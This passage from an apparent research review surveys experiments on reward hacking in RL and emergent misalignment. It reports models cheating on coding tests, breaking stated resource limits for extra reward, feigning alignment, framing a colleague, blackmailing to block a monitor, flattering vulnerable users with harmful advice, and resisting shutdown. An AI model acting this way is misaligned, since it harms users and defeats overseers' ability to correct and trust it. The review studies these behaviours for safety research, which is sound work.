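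If SFT makes models mention such influences, a zero model may never learn to do so. But RL on the base model could fix the rambling, and clearer reasoning might reveal more of them by itself. In either case, hints that require real calculation could be easier to detect, because the eleven finished models in Dhoot's earlier tests had to write out the working to use them. Running the same tests on RL-Zero would need no new training, since Ai2 has released the weights.

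## Experiments with exploitable rewards and tests of resistance to oversight

The programs that check answers in zero RL can have flaws that allow reward hacking. Several groups have found that learning to exploit such flaws can also make a model behave badly in situations unrelated to the training task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. None of the main experiments used a zero model, but some started from a model close to a base model, and one smaller study applied RL directly to base models.

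### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In answers to unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns to cheat through its own trial and error, rather than from examples that someone else wrote, as GPT-4o had.

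The team at the AI company Anthropic started from a pretrained model and trained it further on synthetic documents describing ways to make a coding test pass when the program doesn't work. They then gave it a small warm start, using only coding transcripts from an earlier training run. Next, they ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the tricks in the documents earned the reward. In a second version, the team described the tricks in the prompt instead of in documents. Without the documents or the prompt descriptions, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find the tricks at all.

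The team then gave the models six tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Models that had learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful aims of their own.

This experiment is closer to zero RL than most, because no general safety training came between pretraining and RL. It still had a cold start, and the model may have picked up some of Claude's usual habits from transcripts of an earlier production run.

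Preventing the cheating, adding safety training on a more varied set of situations, and inoculation prompting each reduced the wider misbehaviour. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. A developer could also fix the checker or change the prompt in a zero run, but with added safety training it would no longer be a pure zero run.

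### The reproduction on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the result depended on the company's own models and tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight reasoning models. The RL tasks were competition programming problems with three deliberate loopholes.

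In the version closest to zero RL, the team trained the Olmo 3 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 70,000 documents describing the loopholes. They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 instruction examples to teach the chat format, tool use and basic instruction following. These examples came from Olmo 3's post-training data, which includes safety prompts, so the models had probably seen some refusals before RL.

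All four Olmo runs learned to cheat. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in each.

| Olmo 3 run | Average of six tests | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Blocking a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| 7B, second | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| 32B, first | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| 32B, second | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

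The four tests shown account for the whole average, so the scores on the other two must have been close to zero. Most of the misalignment comes from the test in the last column, where the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It learns that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can then invent a violation. Without this test, the first 7B run would average 2.4% instead of 12.8%. The results therefore show a serious failure in one kind of situation and only a small change elsewhere.

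As a control, the team also ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. The 32B models were clearly more misaligned than their control. The difference was less certain for the 7B model because its control also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so some of the model's score may come from the rest of its training rather than from cheating. The documents had also raised the 32B model's misalignment score before RL began, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see in their experiment.

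In another version, the team started from Olmo 3 models that had already gone through SFT and from the finished GPT-OSS models. They described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. Among the most misaligned of these runs, the average was between 4.0% and 6.4%, and the rate of framing a colleague reached 27%.

Inoculation prompting did not clearly help. In one set of six runs with different prompts, the highest rates of blocking the monitor and framing a colleague came from runs with inoculation prompts.

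The original graders sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misalignment, a problem that is more common with small open models than with Claude. Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter grader that flags only clear signs of misalignment, such as deception, power-seeking or deliberate harm. Tests of zero models would need the same precaution, since these models can ramble and mix languages.

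The finding about unfaithful reasoning in the previous section also comes from this reproduction. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the models more often wrote out an attempt at an honest solution and then submitted a cheat, while with no penalty their reasoning mentioned the cheat more often. The penalty may keep the reasoning close to what the original model would write, while the reward changes the code. The team compared only a few runs and does not claim a general effect. DeepSeek's penalty for R1-Zero was also 20 times smaller.

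### Would a zero model find the loopholes?

RL can only reinforce a trick that the model sometimes tries. In AISI's tests before RL, models without the documents never used the loopholes unless the prompt described them, and models with the documents did so very rarely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) raises the question of whether cheating comes purely from RL or already exists in a hidden form after pretraining and SFT.

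A long training run gives a model more chances to find rare tricks. If a base model successfully uses a trick in one of every 10,000 answers, a run as long as R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million answers, would include about 530 examples even if the rate never rose. GRPO also strongly reinforces rare successes.

Mathematics problems with a single correct number give the model fewer ways to use such tricks than programming tasks, where its code runs alongside the tests.

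### Cheating that spread, and cheating that did not

A team at MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, got a very different result in 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a wide variety of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models found ways to cheat without hints or documents about cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

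The cheating carried over to some new tasks. In one, a model could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed, and this cheating increased steadily during training. But on the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, both models had failure rates of about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor-blocking test even before training.

The MATS models cheated most on tasks that resembled their training or had an obvious score. On other tasks, they often tried one idea and gave up. This looks like an inconsistent form of what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward. That is a much narrower problem than a general willingness to do harm.

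In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the opposite with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that passing required wrong results and an honest solution would fail. The formula in the theory section predicts that tricks will take over completely in this case. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time.

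Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an index that combines ten measures of misalignment. With an inoculation prompt, cheating models scored about the same as models that had not learned to cheat.

The team then tried to deliver the same message through documents, training the model on about 56,000 texts that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Jose and Stastny think pretraining text already links cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the documents strengthened this link. If they are right, a base model has the link before any post-training, so skipping SFT would not protect a zero model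 from it.

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Starting point | How the model learned of the tricks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretrained model with documents and a small warm start, in the main version | Documents or prompt | Strong |
| AISI, documents | Olmo 3 base models with documents and 100,000 instruction examples | Documents | Mostly in one test |
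| AISI, prompts | Olmo 3 after SFT, and finished GPT-OSS models | Prompt | Low and uneven |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompt, sometimes with documents | Strong |
| MATS | Finished GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 | By themselves | Almost none |

Earlier safety training does not fully explain the MATS result, because Llama had also been through post-training and both MATS models became broadly misaligned when the team used SFT instead of RL. A better, narrower explanation is that GPT-OSS and Kimi, unlike the Llama and Olmo models, had already been through a lot of RL as reasoning models, which may have taught them to treat passing a test as separate from doing harm. But the pattern has exceptions, since the smaller GPT-OSS model tried to block the monitor in 18% of AISI's trials in one prompted run.

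Misalignment can spread without documents about cheating, since prompts were enough in three of the experiments. However, in every experiment that found much misalignment, the model had been told about the tricks in advance. A model that has read about "reward hacking" may connect a trick with everything else it has read on the subject, whereas one that stumbles on the trick may treat it as one more way to pass. This seems the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing only how the model learns of the tricks.

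Disobedience alone doesn't seem to cause misalignment. Partway through training, the MATS team told the models in an added prompt that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and their results on the misalignment tests barely changed.

Task variety could matter as well. AISI's three loopholes worked on every problem, so a model could learn a general rule to cheat. The MATS tasks needed many different tricks, which may have taught separate skills instead. But Anthropic's production tasks were probably at least as varied, and misalignment spread there, which weakens this explanation.

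Published results may also exaggerate how often misalignment spreads. One commenter on the MATS work said that several private attempts to produce it through RL had failed and gone unpublished.

A zero model would resemble Anthropic's in its starting point and the MATS models in discovering tricks by itself, so the existing experiments suggest different conclusions about how it would behave. A direct test, which is still missing, would apply RL to an untouched base checkpoint on tasks with loopholes that nobody has described to the model.

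Fine-tuning experiments offer limited evidence about how the starting model affects misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the 12 became consistently more misaligned than their copies, and both had over 200 billion parameters. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which ended up 3.1 and 4.4 points worse in two runs on a ten-point scale. Its base version ended up 1.3 and 2.3 points worse, and only the second difference was statistically significant.

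Models that started out better aligned generally lost more alignment. A base model may have less good behaviour to lose, so a smaller drop does not mean it ends up safer. RL could also affect a base model differently from SFT.

### Base models rewarded for pleasing people

The most direct evidence about RL on base models comes from a study that used a different kind of reward. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 instruct models with GRPO to give replies that users would like. Another language model played the user and scored each reply. Half of these simulated users wanted sensible advice, and the other half wanted approval for something harmful.

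The trained model learned which users it could please with bad advice. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained model praises the idea and says the user would be a fool not to try. When a worried new parent asks about smoking to relieve stress, the trained model suggests healthy alternatives instead.

Larger models exploited users less when they played a therapist and the prompt described the user as vulnerable. They exploited users more when they acted as a general assistant or discussed politics, probably because they were better at picking up hints about what the user wanted to hear.

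To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, the team also trained two base models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, in the therapist setting. Both exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest instruct models did, while instruct models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training, which base models lack. Safety training makes harmful replies rare, so RL has few of them to reinforce.

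This was RL directly on a base model, but not strictly zero RL, because a language model set the reward. It also covers only two older models in one setting. Still, it fits the Olmo 3 results in the section on harmful requests, where the zero model trained on another model's grades was the least safe of the five.

Testing the models before training would not have revealed the problem, because the instruct versions of Qwen1.5 with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two kinds of user alike at first. By the end of training, the 4B model was exploiting vulnerable users more than the two smaller models in the family did.

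### Rewards that pay for breaking a stated limit

Even an accurate reward can encourage bad behaviour. The tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) set a clear limit in the instructions but reward the model for exceeding it. In one task, the model completes as many computing jobs as it can with a fixed allowance of requests to an outside service. Going over the allowance lets it finish more jobs and earn a higher reward. The checker counts the finished jobs correctly but does not check whether the model was allowed to make the extra requests.

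Shen compared training on this reward alone with training that subtracts 1 whenever the model breaks a limit. If the best result within the limit earns $V_c$ and the best result outside it earns $V_s$, a penalty $\lambda$ makes obeying the better strategy when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

For example, if a model can earn 0.7 within its allowance and 0.9 by exceeding it, any penalty above 0.2 is enough in principle. The table shows the results of 48 attempts per model and condition.

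| Measure | Starting model | Trained on the task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done with the limit in force | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models met the minimum goal every time, so every failure in the first row came from exceeding the limit. The penalized model did much more work when the instructions allowed more requests, so the penalty did not just make it do less work regardless of the instructions.

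The starting model that Shen calls "Base" is Qwen3.5-4B, which is described as "post-trained" in a copy of the developer's description on Mirai's page for a compressed version. Qwen releases the pretrained-only model separately as Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The 72.9% is therefore the score of a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and the drop to 25.0% shows that RL overrode that training. A true base model might score lower before RL.

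On nine tasks where the starting model never broke the limit, the trained model broke it in 32 of 36 attempts. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model ended up breaking the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on the computing-job task.

The penalty was better at preventing violations than at correcting them. When Shen added it after the model had learned to break limits, the model still committed a violation in 34 of 48 attempts on that task after further training, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty.

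These results matter most for zero RL on tasks with tools, budgets or permissions, because a zero model would have had no earlier training to respect limits.

### What blocking a monitor does and doesn't measure

The test of whether a model tries to block a monitor comes closest to measuring resistance to oversight here. In Jose and Stastny's version, the model learns that its company is about to introduce a system that reads the model's internal activity and can detect any misalignment. The model also receives information that it could use for blackmail to stop the system. A run counts as a failure if either the model's emails or the full record, including its reasoning, shows misalignment.

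The scenario is adapted from earlier experiments in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The newer test keeps the opportunity for blackmail but replaces the threat of shutdown with the threat of monitoring.

A model that fails the test will act against its overseers, at least in a story like this one. If it does so to protect itself or its goals, it could resist being turned off for the same reason. But nobody in the test tries to turn the model off, so the test doesn't measure whether it would accept shutdown. A model might resist surveillance and still stop when asked, or leave the monitor alone but ignore a shutdown notice so that it can finish its work.

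Researchers have long distinguished tolerating shutdown from avoiding deception and keeping safety measures working. A 2015 definition of corrigibility, or acceptance of correction, lists them separately. A test of whether a model blocks a monitor mainly concerns keeping safety measures working.

Factors other than learned cheating also affect this test's results. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the documents alone raised the failure rate on this test before RL began, but not on the other tests. A zero model's score would therefore mean little unless compared with its base model's score.

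### Tests of shutdown itself

Schlatter and colleagues ran the broadest shutdown test so far, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). They gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. In BlueDot's smaller replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

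Confusion about priorities explains much of these results, though they could also reflect a wish to survive. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the resistance disappear in three models by explaining how to shut down. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was to let a more capable system replace the model. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that. Thorstad points out that most of the resistance that remained after instructions were clarified came from a single model.

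Tests define resistance differently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, arguing against the shutdown and using a person's guilt to prevent it. Asking to postpone the shutdown also counts, but offering to finish tasks or export data beforehand does not. Schlatter and colleagues measured actions, so a model that pleaded but then complied would pass their test and fail under these rules.

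A search found no shutdown tests of zero models. The models that Thorstad and BlueDot name are all commercial products with extensive post-training, so their results are weak evidence about a model trained directly from a base checkpoint. Newer methods could make such a test easier. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026) is designed to turn any record of a model's actions into a shutdown evaluation.

Shutdown tests are harder to interpret for zero models, because these models may follow instructions badly in general, as R1-Zero's low IFEval score suggests. A zero model might keep working after a shutdown notice because it fails to act on any new instruction mid-task. A useful control would be a harmless notice in the same place, such as one telling the model to switch to a different list of problems. If the model ignored both notices equally often, poor instruction following would be the likely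 cause. If it switched lists when told to but kept working when told to shut down, that would be much better evidence of resistance.
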